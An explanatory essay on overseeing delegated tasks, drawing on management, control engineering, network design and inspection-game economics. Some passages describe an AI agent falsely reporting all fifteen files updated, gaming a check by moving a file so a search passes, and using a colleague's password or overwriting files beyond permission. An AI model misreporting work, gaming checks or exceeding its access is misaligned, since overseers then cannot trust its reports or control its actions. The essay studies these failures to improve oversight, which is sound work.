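# Monitoring delegated tasks: why an order does not guarantee execution, and how oversight of people and machines is organised

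## Where an order can fail on its way to a finished task

Delegation means giving a task to someone else while staying answerable for the result. Any organisation larger than one person depends on it, but the person who gives the order does not do the work and may not see it. Monitoring means gathering information about that work, during or after it. Managers, army officers, safety regulators and economists have all written about how much monitoring delegated work needs. In the 2020s, the builders of AI systems met the same problem in software that acts on its users' behalf.

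Most of what can go wrong with an order can happen in a small office job. A firm has moved, and its manager asks an assistant to put the new postal address into fifteen contract files. By the end of the afternoon, fourteen files have the new address and the eleventh still has the old one, but the assistant tells the manager that all fifteen are updated.

The manager is the delegator, who gives someone else a task and stays answerable for it, and the assistant is the delegate, who receives the task. Economists call them the "principal" and the "agent". In computing, the term "AI agent" has the narrower meaning of an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by acting on files, programs or websites. The assistant in this story could be a person or an AI agent, and either could leave the eleventh file unchanged.

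At two o'clock that afternoon, the assistant sends the manager an acknowledgement, "Will do", which confirms that the order arrived but not that anyone carried it out. At five, the assistant sends a report, "All fifteen updated", which is the delegate's own account of the work. If the editing log on the assistant's computer lists only fourteen saved files, the report is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the delegate's own record shows nobody did. The term applies whether the assistant lied, lost count, or assumed that a save went through.

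### The steps from order to result

For a task to end well, the manager has to send the order, and the assistant has to receive, understand and accept it. The assistant then has to be able to do the work, start it and finish it. Finally, the work has to have its intended effect, and the report on it has to be true.

An order can fail at the sending stage if the sender words it too casually. When a manager says in passing, "We should sort those addresses out", and means it as an order, the assistant can take it for a remark. In *Notes on Combat*, instructions drawn up after the fighting in Tunisia, the American general Patton (1943) forbade "inaccurate and conversational orders" and wanted an order to a squad to be as exact as one to an army corps, though much shorter. To check receipt, he required anyone given an oral order to repeat it back. Repetition catches a lost or garbled message,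 but it is a weaker test of understanding. An assistant can recite "all fifteen contract files" word for word and still believe that the eleventh does not count because it has "draft" in its name.

People can also receive and understand an order but give it low priority. In *Follow up*, a commentary by a US Air Force squadron commander, Turk (2006) recalls a director who handed out assignments at every weekly staff meeting. After one meeting at which Turk's name came up four times, the deputy director told him to do what he could and forget the rest, because the director "will never follow up". At later meetings the director handed out more assignments without asking about the old ones, and the staff had to work out the director's priorities for themselves. This is one officer's recollection, and his branch did try to do all the work, but in his account orders fail without anyone refusing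 them.

The task must also be possible. A colleague may have the eleventh file open, which blocks any change to it, or the assistant may lack the password. Obstacles like these often come to light only after the work has started, so the steps do not always happen in this order. The assistant may also fail to start the task, often simply by forgetting it.

A delegate can be good at every part of a long repetitive job and still fail at the whole of it fairly often. An assistant working through fifteen files, for example, may stop to answer the telephone after the tenth and come back to the twelfth, skipping one. If a delegate handles each file correctly 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all fifteen come out right is 0.99 to the fifteenth power, or about 86 percent. At 95 percent per file, it falls to about 46 percent. *From Language Models to World-Acting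 Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of AI agents, uses the same formula, p to the power k, for a system that has to succeed k times in a row.

Even a finished job can be useless. The firm may print its contracts from a copy of the files on another server, or the manager may have given the wrong postcode. In either case, the assistant has done everything in the order, but the post still goes to the wrong building. The remaining step is the report, where the typical failure is a message like the one the manager received at five o'clock.

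### Four causes behind one unchanged file

The eleventh file looks the same to the manager whatever the reason for its condition, but the remedy depends on the reason. In *The Control Function of Management*, Merchant (1982) argues that controls are needed because people are sometimes unable and sometimes unwilling to act in the organisation's interest. He adds that they do not always understand what others expect of them, and he groups misunderstanding with missing ability, training and information as personal limitations. These causes are worth separating. An assistant without the password needs to be given it, one who thought the draft did not count needs a list of fifteen file names, and one who put the job off because nobody ever asks needs to know that somebody will ask.

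The wrong remedy does little and may do harm. A bonus will not help an assistant who cannot open a locked file, and a training course will not motivate someone who understood the order but expects no follow-up. Punishing unfinished work gives the assistant with the locked file a reason to keep quiet about it.

That last case leads to false reporting, which differs from the other failures because it can accompany any of them. It takes away the manager's chance to repair the damage, though it leaves the file unchanged. If the assistant had written "fourteen updated, the eleventh is locked", the manager could have solved the problem with one telephone call. The remedy is evidence that does not come from the delegate. A delegator needs some even when the delegate is honest, because an honest delegate can be wrong about what happened.

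### Early statements of the principle

The French mining executive Henri Fayol, whose *General and Industrial Management* first appeared in French in 1916, listed commanding and controlling as separate functions of management, alongside planning, organising and coordinating. In a passage from the book reprinted by Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, he describes control as "seeing that everything occurs in conformity with" the rules laid down and the commands given. Nanoglobals' *Management Theory of Henri Fayol* quotes a second wording, in which control consists of "verifying whether everything occurs in conformity with the plan adopted", as well as with instructions and principles. The first wording makes the manager responsible for conformity, while the second only requires the manager to check for it. Both check work against the order or plan, so fifteen files with a wrong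 postcode supplied by the manager would pass.

A blunter version circulates under Patton's name. As Turk gives it, issuing an order or devising a plan is "only about five percent of the responsibility of command", and the other 95 percent is making sure that people carry it out. Turk names no source for the sentence. In Letter of Instruction No. 1, of 6 March 1944, which The Hammock Papers' *Czedekowski, General Patton, 1945* (2016) transcribes, Patton told his corps and division commanders that issuing an order "represents not over 10 percent of your responsibility". The remaining 90 percent was personal supervision on the ground, by the commander and the staff, to assure "proper and vigorous execution". The two sentences share so little wording that Turk's is probably not a garbled copy of the letter, and Patton may well have put the thought both ways. The ten-percent version is safer to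 cite because it comes from a dated document. Both figures are a general's advice on how officers should spend their time, not measurements.

### The same chain for AI agents

Zhu and Cai, whose survey covers work up to the end of August 2026, arrive at a similar chain from the side of software. Tests of AI agents, they observe, tend to measure one of two endpoints: whether the system picked a plausible action, or whether the final state of the task matched a fixed criterion. They call outcome verification "the missing middle" and list what has to hold in between:

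- The system interprets the request correctly.
- The person making the request has the authority to make it.
- Current conditions permit each action.
- The environment, meaning the files, websites or machines involved, executes each action as assumed.
- Someone or something observes the final state and the important side effects.
- Failures set off containment or recovery.

An agent's fluent explanation, Zhu and Cai add, verifies none of these links.

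Unlike the nine steps of the office job, this list leaves out willingness and puts more emphasis on permission. A long-serving assistant knows without asking that the eleventh contract belongs to the legal department, whereas an AI agent with access to the whole folder may change it because the system lets it. Side effects matter for the same reason, since an agent could overwrite the signed copies while updating all fifteen addresses.

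The survey also proposes that anyone testing such systems count four things separately: what the agent attempted, what it technically completed, what it completed within the rules, and what someone outside confirmed. In the example of the fifteen files, the agent might have tried all fifteen and saved fourteen, but used a colleague's password for one of those, leaving thirteen completed within the rules. If nobody has checked the files yet, the confirmed count is zero. The report "All fifteen updated" would then match only the number of files attempted, though it sounds as if someone had confirmed all fifteen updates.

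Zhu and Cai describe their work as a critical review. Their chain is an argument about what safe delegation requires, and they do not estimate how often each link breaks. They also judge more broadly that the means for AI agents to act have grown more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can check the results. They base this judgement on a selection of representative studies and say they have not measured it across the field.

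### Watching the work, checking the result, reading the report

The manager can learn about the fifteen files by watching the assistant work, examining the files, or reading the message.

Reading the assistant's message is the easiest check, but it only shows what the assistant believes or wants the person who delegated the task to believe. Patton warned in his letter that stragglers and walking wounded gave alarming accounts of the battle to justify themselves. The assistant has an incentive to report good news instead, but its account can be self-serving in the same way. Asking "are you sure?" does not solve this, because the answer comes from the same source. A second copy of an AI agent is also a poor judge of the agent's work because, according to Zhu and Cai, a critic that works from the same misleading context as the agent shares its errors.

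Examining the files is verification, which means checking the result, or the record of the work, using evidence other than the delegate's word. Searching the folder for the old address takes seconds and finds the eleventh file whatever caused the failure. If the manager instead opens three files at random and reads them closely, she is carrying out an audit, a detailed check of selected pieces of work, usually after the delegate has finished. By reading three of the fifteen files, she has a one in five chance of finding the bad one, though she may notice a wrong postcode that the search would miss. She could also have the computer count the remaining old addresses after every save and show her the number. This is a closed loop, in which the result of a command is observed and fed back to whoever gave it.

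Checks on results also have limits. They work best when the result has a definite structure, such as a database field, a test that passes or fails, or a record of changes to a file. Zhu and Cai contrast these with requests such as "make this document accurate", which no single test can settle. Such requests need several kinds of check, and a person's judgement for whatever remains unclear. A delegate can also defeat a check by changing what it examines. If the assistant moves the troublesome eleventh file to another folder, the search finds no old addresses and the job looks perfect. Zhu and Cai therefore recommend fixing the objective, and exactly what the check will examine, before the work begins. In this example, that means listing the fifteen files in writing.

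A delegator can find out how a task was done only by watching the work as it happens or checking an accurate record of it. Either can show that the delegate borrowed a password, overwrote a copy or left a file unopened. Economists use the term "hidden action" for what a delegate does that the delegator cannot observe directly, and this covers most everyday work.

### Why a delegator cannot watch everything

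The most obvious obstacle to watching the assistant work is time. A manager who sits beside the assistant for three hours while fifteen addresses are typed could have typed them herself, and she cannot watch ten assistants at once. She may also lack the skill to follow what she sees, especially if she delegated the task because the assistant knows more about it.

Oversight can also fail because people have limited attention. AI agents can ask for supervision through a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Zhu and Cai write that these prompts can come too often, be too technical for the person to judge, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and that people fall into the habit of approving them. A person who approves only the overall plan cannot catch an error in a single step, but reviewing hundreds of steps may cause them to miss the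 one that matters. Requiring approval for everything can also cancel out the benefit of delegating.

Some of what happens between an order and a finished task, such as an assistant misunderstanding the order, cannot be seen even by someone who watches constantly. Merchant warned in 1982 that his field's standard advice, to set a standard, measure performance and correct deviations, is not feasible in many circumstances. Even where it is feasible, he argued, other control techniques are often better.

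Supervisors therefore look at only part of the work, and Patton's 90 percent allowed for this. In The Hammock Papers' transcription, either the commander or his chief of staff, never both at once, was to visit the front each day with one officer from each staff section. The chief of staff assigned each visitor a different sector so that no two covered the same ground, and the visitors were "to observe, not to meddle". Commanders were also to keep a diary recording each order followed by the action that resulted. Patton called it highly prejudicial to give orders to units more than one level of command down. Under this rule, each commander has a manageable number of subordinates but depends on them for news of everyone below.

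Those intermediate supervisors are delegates themselves. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls the traditional supervisor the "final link between planning a job and its execution" and lists heavy workloads and poorly defined responsibilities among the reasons supervision breaks down. It therefore tells employers to measure and audit supervision too. It refers them to guidance that sets the amount of supervision by weighing the risk of the job against the worker's competence. By that rule, a manager can check a reliable assistant's fifteen address changes with one search of the folder at five o'clock, but somebody needs to be with a new contractor before he starts to open a gas line.

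## Why an acknowledgement is not proof that a task was done

Even if the assistant with the fifteen files is honest, able and eager to help, the manager cannot learn the state of the files from "Will do". Engineers face the same problem with valves, heaters and network cables, which have no motives, so a command to one of them can fail without anybody shirking or lying. Their theory covers the part of the problem that remains even when everyone means well.

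### Open and closed loops

A heater on a timer runs for an hour every morning, whatever the weather. A thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off accordingly. Engineers call the timer open-loop control, because it gets no information about the result, and the thermostat closed-loop control.

*Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, shows the errors that can arise when a controller doesn't measure its results. An electric heater has to bring a plate to 150°F. If the room is at 70°F and each watt warms the plate by one degree, 80 watts will heat it to exactly 150°F. An open-loop controller supplies those 80 watts and doesn't measure the plate's temperature, so it can't correct for different conditions. If the room is at 65°F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. If each watt warms it by only 0.9 of a degree,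 it ends up 8 degrees too cold, and 5 watts of stray heat make it 5 degrees too hot.

Boyd then adds a thermometer and a rule that cuts the power by 10 watts for every degree above the target and adds 10 watts for every degree below. This divides the error by 1 + αk, where α is the number of degrees per watt and k is the number of watts of correction per degree. With α at 1 and k at 10, the divisor is 11, so the two 5-degree errors shrink to less than half a degree and the 8-degree error to about 0.7 degrees. The controller works without identifying the cause of the error, because a cold room, a weak heater and stray heat all affect the same temperature reading.

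The weak point of a closed loop is its sensor. If the thermometer reads 10 degrees too high, Boyd's equations give a plate temperature of about 141 degrees, while the thermometer shows about 151. The open-loop heater, which doesn't use a thermometer, would have held 150. Similarly, a manager who adjusts her orders based on her assistant's reports may be worse off when those reports are wrong than if she had given a sensible order and asked for no reports.

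### A light for the command and a light for the valve

An operator in a power station usually sees a valve as a light on a panel. The designer can wire the light to the switch, so that it shows the command, or to a sensor on the valve, so that it shows the valve's position. The two designs look the same to the operator and nearly always give the same reading. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the command and the valve's position differed, and a light that showed only the command added to the operators' confusion.

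*Comments On Safety / Relief Valve Position Monitors* (Renberger, 1980), a letter from a public power utility in Washington State to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives figures on how often such valves stick. In reactors of the Three Mile Island type, relief valves had failed to close properly in five known cases out of about 230 actuations. A light wired to the "close" command would therefore have been right about 98 percent of the time. Operators would have had good reason to trust it, but it would have been wrong whenever a valve failed to close, which is what they needed the light to detect.

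NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that after the accident the regulator called for a position indication in the control room for these valves. One way to get an independent signal is to use acoustic sensors fixed to the outside of a valve or to the pipe beside it, which EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, evaluated. Steam rushing through a valve is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut one. Such a sensor detects the flow itself, which the operator wanted to stop, so it would also detect a valve that still leaks after its stem has moved.

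Software can again hide the difference between a valve's commanded position and its measured one. AVEVA, which makes plant-control software, tells screen designers to fill in the valve symbol based on the measured position if there is one, and the commanded position otherwise. Unless something else on the screen indicates which one the symbol shows, an operator cannot tell.

Even a light wired to the valve can be wrong, and two American authorities disagree about how far to rely on it. The question arose when staff at the Susquehanna nuclear plant did the periodic check of the emergency cooling system from control-room lights, without going to look at the valves. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR) Section 4.5.1* (1986) accepts this, because a search of incident reports had found too few wrong indications to justify a stricter rule, and an engineering code already required someone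 to compare each light with its valve at least every two years. DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1998), which the US Department of Energy wrote for its own facilities, says that a person verifying someone else's work should go to the equipment unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. Its reason is that sensors, transmission lines and displays all fail, and some of these failures have gone unnoticed for a long time. This weakens the NRC's argument somewhat, since incident reports don't include faults that nobody has noticed.

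### The end-to-end argument

Computer networks pose the same problem over a longer chain. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked what it takes to move a file safely from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. A program on A reads the file from the disk and passes it to the network software, which cuts it into packets. The network carries the packets to B. Software there unpacks the data and hands them to a second program, which writes them to B's disk. Saltzer and colleagues listed five threats to this transfer:

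- A's disk may return wrong data, even if the file was correct when it was stored.
- Software on either machine may make a mistake while copying the data.
- A processor or its memory may suffer a momentary fault during the copying.
- The network may alter, lose or duplicate a packet.
- Either machine may crash partway through, after doing an unknown amount of the work.

A designer could try to strengthen every step with duplicate copies and retries. Saltzer and colleagues thought this uneconomical and partly beyond the designer's control, since it would require faultless programs, some of which other people write. They proposed adding one check at the end. Each file has a checksum, a short number computed from its contents that almost any change to the file would alter. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If it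 matches the original's checksum, the transfer is complete; otherwise, the program can start again from the beginning.

Even a perfectly reliable network would remove only the fourth threat on the list, so the file would still need a final check. With that check in place, the network's reliability affects how long the job takes but not whether the file is right. This is the end-to-end argument, which holds that only the programs at the two ends have enough information to establish that the job is done.

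A network at M.I.T. checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that link one network to another, so programmers there assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault and began to swap two bytes about once in every million while copying data from one part of its memory to another. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted although the network had checked every hop. Their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

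Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent a confirmation back to the sender each time it delivered a message. This helped to control congestion but was of little use to the programs that used the network. A sender needs to know whether the other computer acted on the message, and "all manner of disaster" can strike between delivery and action. Only the program that does the work can send the useful acknowledgement, which is "I did it" or "I didn't".

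In the office example, "Will do" confirms only that the request arrived, while "All fifteen updated" claims that the work is done. The manager needs the second kind of reply, but it can be false, as the eleventh file shows. The file transfer requires more than a claim, because B has to return a checksum computed from the finished copy. This serves the same purpose as the manager's count of remaining old addresses. The method guards against faults but offers little protection against deceit, because a program on B that had been given the original checksum could send it back without reading the copy.

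Saltzer and colleagues note that checks along the way are still useful. They imagine a network that loses one packet in every hundred. A file of 100 packets has about a 37 percent chance of arriving complete, and a file of 1,000 has about one chance in 23,000. A sender who checked only at the end would have to transmit the larger file some 23,000 times on average, while resending each lost packet during the transfer would take only about ten extra packets. These early checks need not be perfect, because the final one catches what they miss, so how reliable to make them depends on how much effort that takes. For the same reason, a bank whose audits would find a withdrawal from the wrong account, and would also find errors in the underlying database, may do better with a cheap method that makes database errors rare than with an expensive one that eliminates them.

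### The Two Generals problem

An "I did it" has to travel back to the sender, and it can get lost like any other message. Computer scientists have proved that no number of further messages, such as an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, is enough to solve this problem. The computer scientist Jim Gray described it in 1978 as the problem of two generals, according to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), though it had appeared before under another name.

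In the version given in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or be captured. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but B does not know that it did, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the same problem arises with each new message.

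The proof removes messages one at a time. Suppose a plan guaranteed a joint attack after five messages. The general who sends the fifth never learns whether it arrived, so the plan must have him attack either way. Because the plan guarantees that the two attack together, the other general must also attack even if the fifth message never arrives. The fifth message is therefore unnecessary, and four would be enough. The same argument removes the fourth message, then the third, until none are left. But without any message, General B has never heard of the attack, so no such plan can exist. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, the generals can be sure of acting together only by fixing the outcome beforehand, for instance by having both attack whatever happens.

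The two generals problem remains even if every messenger gets through, because each general has to allow for the possibility that a messenger did not. Dahlin's lecture notes for a course on computer systems apply this result to moving $100 from a bank account to a credit card account. Two machines on an unreliable network cannot guarantee that they will both make the change at the same moment, even if no message is lost and neither machine crashes.

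Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of levels of knowledge. When the first message arrives, B knows about the plan. When the reply arrives, A knows that B knows. Each delivery adds at most one level, but a guaranteed joint attack requires the whole infinite series, which they call common knowledge. According to their theorem, as restated in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals can never have common knowledge that even one message got through.

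Most delegated work needs much less than this. A manager who receives a truthful "I did it" knows that the files are done, and it hardly matters whether the assistant knows that she knows. The proof matters when each side's action does harm unless the other side acts too. It also rules out only certainty, and a high probability is easy to reach. If each messenger has a one in ten chance of capture and the captures are independent, sending three with the same order leaves one chance in a thousand that none arrives, and a general who accepts that risk can attack.

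### Silence and repeated orders

Delegators usually encounter this problem when they hear nothing back. A manager who has heard nothing by four o'clock cannot tell whether the order went astray or whether the assistant fell ill, is halfway through, or finished and sent a report that never arrived. Computers face the same ambiguity. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a sender cannot reliably detect a crash at the other end, because the acknowledgement may just be lost or late.

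Designers deal with this by setting a timeout, a period after which the sender treats a missing reply as a failure and responds, usually by sending the order again. A short timeout can lead the sender to mistake slow work for failure, while a long one delays the discovery of real failures. A heartbeat, a brief signal that a machine sends at regular intervals while it is running, lets the sender detect a probable crash without waiting for the job to finish. It shows that the machine is running, but not that the work is progressing. A program stuck in a loop can keep sending heartbeats, just as an assistant can keep saying they are working on a task without making progress.

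Sending an order again is also risky. If the order arrived and only the reply was lost, the delegate now has it twice. This does no harm if the order is to change the address to 12 Mill Road, because the second change leaves the files as they were. But if the order is to pay the removal firm $500, the firm gets $1,000. Programmers call an order idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Rewording an order can often make it idempotent. "Bring the balance on invoice 318 to zero" leads to only one payment, however many times the manager sends it, provided the assistant checks the balance before paying.

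Where rewording does not work, the sender can number each order and keep the same number on every repeat, while the delegate keeps a list of the numbers already dealt with. Saltzer and colleagues explain that when a program repeats a request, the network handles the repeat as a new message, so only the programs at the ends can recognise it as a duplicate. They had used this in SWALLOW, a system for storing data on remote machines. Each request to write data named the object and its version, so duplicates could be recognised. A repeated request to read data produced a second answer, which the requester could throw away. This let SWALLOW do without delivery acknowledgements, which halved the number of messages. It still acknowledged writes, to confirm that the data were safely stored.

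An order to several delegates is harder to coordinate when it makes sense only if all of them carry it out. Computer scientists devised the two-phase commit for this case. A coordinator asks every participant whether it can do its part, each one prepares and promises, and the coordinator gives the go-ahead only after receiving all the promises. The Two Generals problem remains, though. A participant that has promised and then receives no further message may have to wait, because it cannot tell whether the others have gone ahead.

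### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Government programmes often depend on the consent of many parties, and usually have no protocol for obtaining it. In Oakland, California, the US Economic Development Administration (EDA) paid for a project to create permanent jobs for minority workers. Builders would put up a hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal, expand and hire the workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was there, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, whose book *Implementation* (1973) made the case famous, found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as the need for the parties to keep to their agreements after reaching them.

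According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation*, a programme needs a clearance at each of a series of decision points, so its chance of success falls as the number of clearances grows. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in Oakland. If each is 99 percent likely and all are independent, multiplying the probabilities, as with the fifteen files, gives about a 49 percent chance of getting all 70. At 95 percent each, the chance is about 3 percent, and it falls below half by the fourteenth agreement.

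The calculation also assumes that everyone gets only one chance to agree. The table shows how much the result changes if any agreement that fails gets a second attempt, with the same chance of success as the first.

| Chance of each agreement | All 70, one attempt each | All 70, up to two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. An official who has approved five stages of a project has a stake in the sixth, and a hesitant party may join once others have. If either all 70 agreements are reached or none are, the chance of getting all of them is the same as the chance of getting one. Alexander, in *Improbable Implementation* (online 2008), credits Bowen (1982) with relaxing this assumption and so improving the outlook for implementation. Negotiators can also reduce the number of separate agreements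 needed by bundling them. If they combine the 70 into ten packages, each with a 95 percent chance, they have about a 60 percent chance of getting them all.

Alexander says the original model leads to a paradox, because its figures make the success of any federal programme surprising. Some programmes do succeed, so the 3 percent is a poor forecast for a real one. It is better read as the chance of success when each step gets only one attempt and nobody follows up. Second attempts have limits. They take time, and an official who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again. They also require somebody to notice that the first attempt failed.

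### Recognising a correct result

To notice a failure, a person or machine must be able to compare what happened with what should have happened. Boyd's controller has a target of 150 degrees, computer A has the checksum of the original file, and the manager has a new address to search for. Each check takes far less effort than the work itself and requires little of the delegate's skill.

Other orders are harder to check. If the manager is not a lawyer and asks for a sound legal opinion on the eleventh contract, she can confirm that an opinion arrived and that it concerns the right contract, but not that it is sound. Asking for a second attempt does not help, because she would not know which one to keep. She can bring in another lawyer or, if the work allows, split the task into parts she can verify.

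It also matters who can spot the error and when. Saltzer and colleagues, who call their argument a guideline and not an absolute rule, compare a telephone conversation with a recorded message. In a conversation, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so the network should deliver slightly damaged sound at once rather than delay it for corrections. Someone playing back a recording has nobody to ask, so the network should take the time to get it right. The owners of the corrupted files at M.I.T. had nobody to ask either, and they could repair the damage only because they still had the old listings.

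## What economic theory says about how much to check

Economists built their theory of monitoring around the possibility that an assistant takes more care when expecting a check, unlike a valve, which sticks just as often when an operator is coming to inspect it. They assume that delegates understand the job and can do it, but make an effort only when it benefits them. Many real assistants are more conscientious, but the assumption lets a manager calculate how often to check and when a check costs more than it saves.

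### Paying for results instead of watching

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The total weight they load doesn't show how much each man contributed, so each can ease off partly at the other's expense. Somebody has to watch them work, and Alchian and Demsetz trace the existence of firms to this need.

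A manager could pay a delegate who works alone for results instead of checking on him, but results depend on luck as well as effort. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. The repairman minds risk and the machine's owner doesn't. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 1/4 for putting in an effort of 1 (the units are arbitrary). If she sees only how long the machine runs, a flat wage gives him no reason to work. Her best contract then pays him 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time and 1 if it runs three times as long.

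This contract makes the repairman pay for breakdowns he could not have prevented. He dislikes that risk, so tying his pay to the machine's performance closely enough to get full effort would cost the owner too much. His effort is 1/2 instead of 1, and a weighted sum of the two parties' gains falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

Information about the work can recover some of this loss. If the machine also contains a part that the repairman cannot influence, an owner who finds out which part failed can pay him more when the failure was not his fault. Holmstrom proved that any free signal, even from casual supervision, is worth having if it adds information about effort to what the result already gives. His theorem doesn't quantify that value, which may be tiny, so it cannot settle whether a check that costs money is worthwhile. To reduce the cost of checking, he suggests investigating only when the result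 is bad, or investigating at random.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found two cases in which monitoring gains nothing. In the first, the result reveals the delegate's action with certainty. In the second, the delegate doesn't mind risk, so he can bear the gains and losses himself, like a taxi driver who rents the cab for a fixed sum and keeps the fares. Few employees could take on that risk. An assistant who had to compensate the firm for every misdirected contract would want a much higher salary or would look for another job.

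### The inspection game

Holmstrom's owner fixes the terms in advance and keeps to them, but a busy manager decides each afternoon whether to check, and would rather not spend the time. Game theorists study her situation as the inspection game, which *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) credits to the mathematician Melvin Dresher.

Suppose the assistant can shirk by leaving a task undone and reporting it as finished. The assistant gains 10 if the shirking goes unnoticed and loses 90 if the manager finds out. A check costs the manager 5 and always uncovers shirking in time to prevent a loss of 100.

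| | Assistant works | Assistant shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager checks | Manager −5, assistant 0 | Manager −5, assistant −90 |
| Manager doesn't check | Manager 0, assistant 0 | Manager −100, assistant +10 |

The manager and the assistant cannot settle into fixed habits. If the manager always checks, the assistant always works, so the checks find nothing and she stops. The assistant then starts to shirk, and she has to check again. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), such a game has only one equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In that equilibrium, the manager randomly chooses whether to check and the assistant whether to work, each with a particular probability.

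Suppose the manager checks a share p of tasks, and the assistant gains g from shirking unseen but loses F if caught. An assistant who shirks then gains g with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. The expected gain equals the expected loss when (1 − p)g = pF, which gives p = g/(g + F), or 10/100. The assistant would always shirk if the manager checked less than 10 percent of tasks, and never if she checked more.

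The manager's costs determine how often the assistant shirks. Let k be the cost of a check, L the loss it prevents, and q the share of tasks on which the assistant shirks. Leaving a task unchecked costs qL on average, which equals the cost of a check when q = k/L, or 5/100. The manager checks 10 percent of tasks and the assistant shirks on 5 percent. She loses an average of 5 per task, 0.5 on checks and 4.5 on shirking she misses.

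### Why a larger penalty may not reduce shirking

The penalty F appears only in the formula for the check rate. If the firm raises it from 90 to 190, the manager checks 5 percent of tasks instead of 10, and the assistant still shirks on 5 percent. The harsher penalty would deter the assistant if the manager kept checking as often, but it also gives her a reason to check less. Uncaught shirking rises slightly, from 4.5 to 4.75 tasks in a hundred.

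Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about police and criminals in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. He was arguing against the economist Gary Becker, who had suggested in 1968 that the state should combine the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of arrest. He concluded that a government that wants less crime has to change the incentives of the police. In the office, this means changing the manager's incentives through k or L. If a search tool cuts the cost of a check from 5 to 2, shirking falls to 2 percent. If a check still costs 5 but the manager bears only 20 of the 100 that the firm loses, shirking rises to 25 percent. If she bears less than 5, she never checks and the assistant always shirks.

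Critics disputed Tsebelis's assumptions. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the dispute, including the objection by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) that offenders and police usually choose how much to offend or enforce, whereas Tsebelis let them choose only whether to. When both sides can adjust how much they do, penalties do affect crime. Franckx studied delegates who choose among several levels of compliance. Small changes in the fines did not change their behaviour, but large ones could change which levels they chose between. Tsebelis defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two further models, one of which also gave each side more than two options.

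Tsebelis's result also requires that the checker gain nothing from the penalty. In *A quantum extension to inspection game*, the employer keeps the wage of a worker caught shirking, and the shirking rate equals the cost of a check divided by the wage. If a check costs 5, doubling the wage from 100 to 200 halves the shirking rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Tsebelis's result therefore doesn't apply to every kind of punishment, but it does suggest that a manager who announces harsher penalties may end up checking less.

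### A checker who can commit

Both rates depend on the manager deciding afresh each time whether to check. Suppose instead that a computer picks one task in ten at random and she has to check it. An assistant who knows this gains nothing by shirking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves, for games of this form, that a checker who can commit to a rate in advance should announce the same rate she would have used without committing, and that the delegate then complies every time. If the assistant might still shirk when it brings neither gain nor loss, the manager can announce a slightly higher rate. Committing cuts her cost per task from 5 to about 0.5.

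| Case | Tasks checked | Tasks shirked | Manager's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| No commitment, penalty raised to 190 | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| No commitment, a check costs 2 | 10% | 2% | 2 |
| Commitment | 10% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Commitment, penalty raised to 190 | 5% | 0% | 0.25 |

If the person delegating a task can commit in advance to how often they will check it, a larger penalty saves money, as Becker thought. But the penalty cannot grow without limit. These models assume that a check never mistakes bad luck for shirking. Real checks do, so a very large penalty would sometimes fall on an assistant whose save had failed without warning.

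Committing to a plan of checks is hard because once the assistant complies every time, each check costs 5 and finds nothing, so a busy manager will skip it. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) discusses ways to hold her to the plan. One is to have someone else set the schedule. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator BaFin decides which banks to audit, and the Bundesbank carries out the audits. The ECB and BaFin don't bear the cost of the audits they order, so they have no reason to put them off. Another way is for a checker with many delegates to inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed over 44,000 facilities inspected in the twelve months to April 2021.

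### How many checks it takes to find a fault

The inspection game gives the check rate that deters a calculating delegate. A manager may also want to know how much work is faulty, whatever the cause, and she does not need a theory of motives to find that out.

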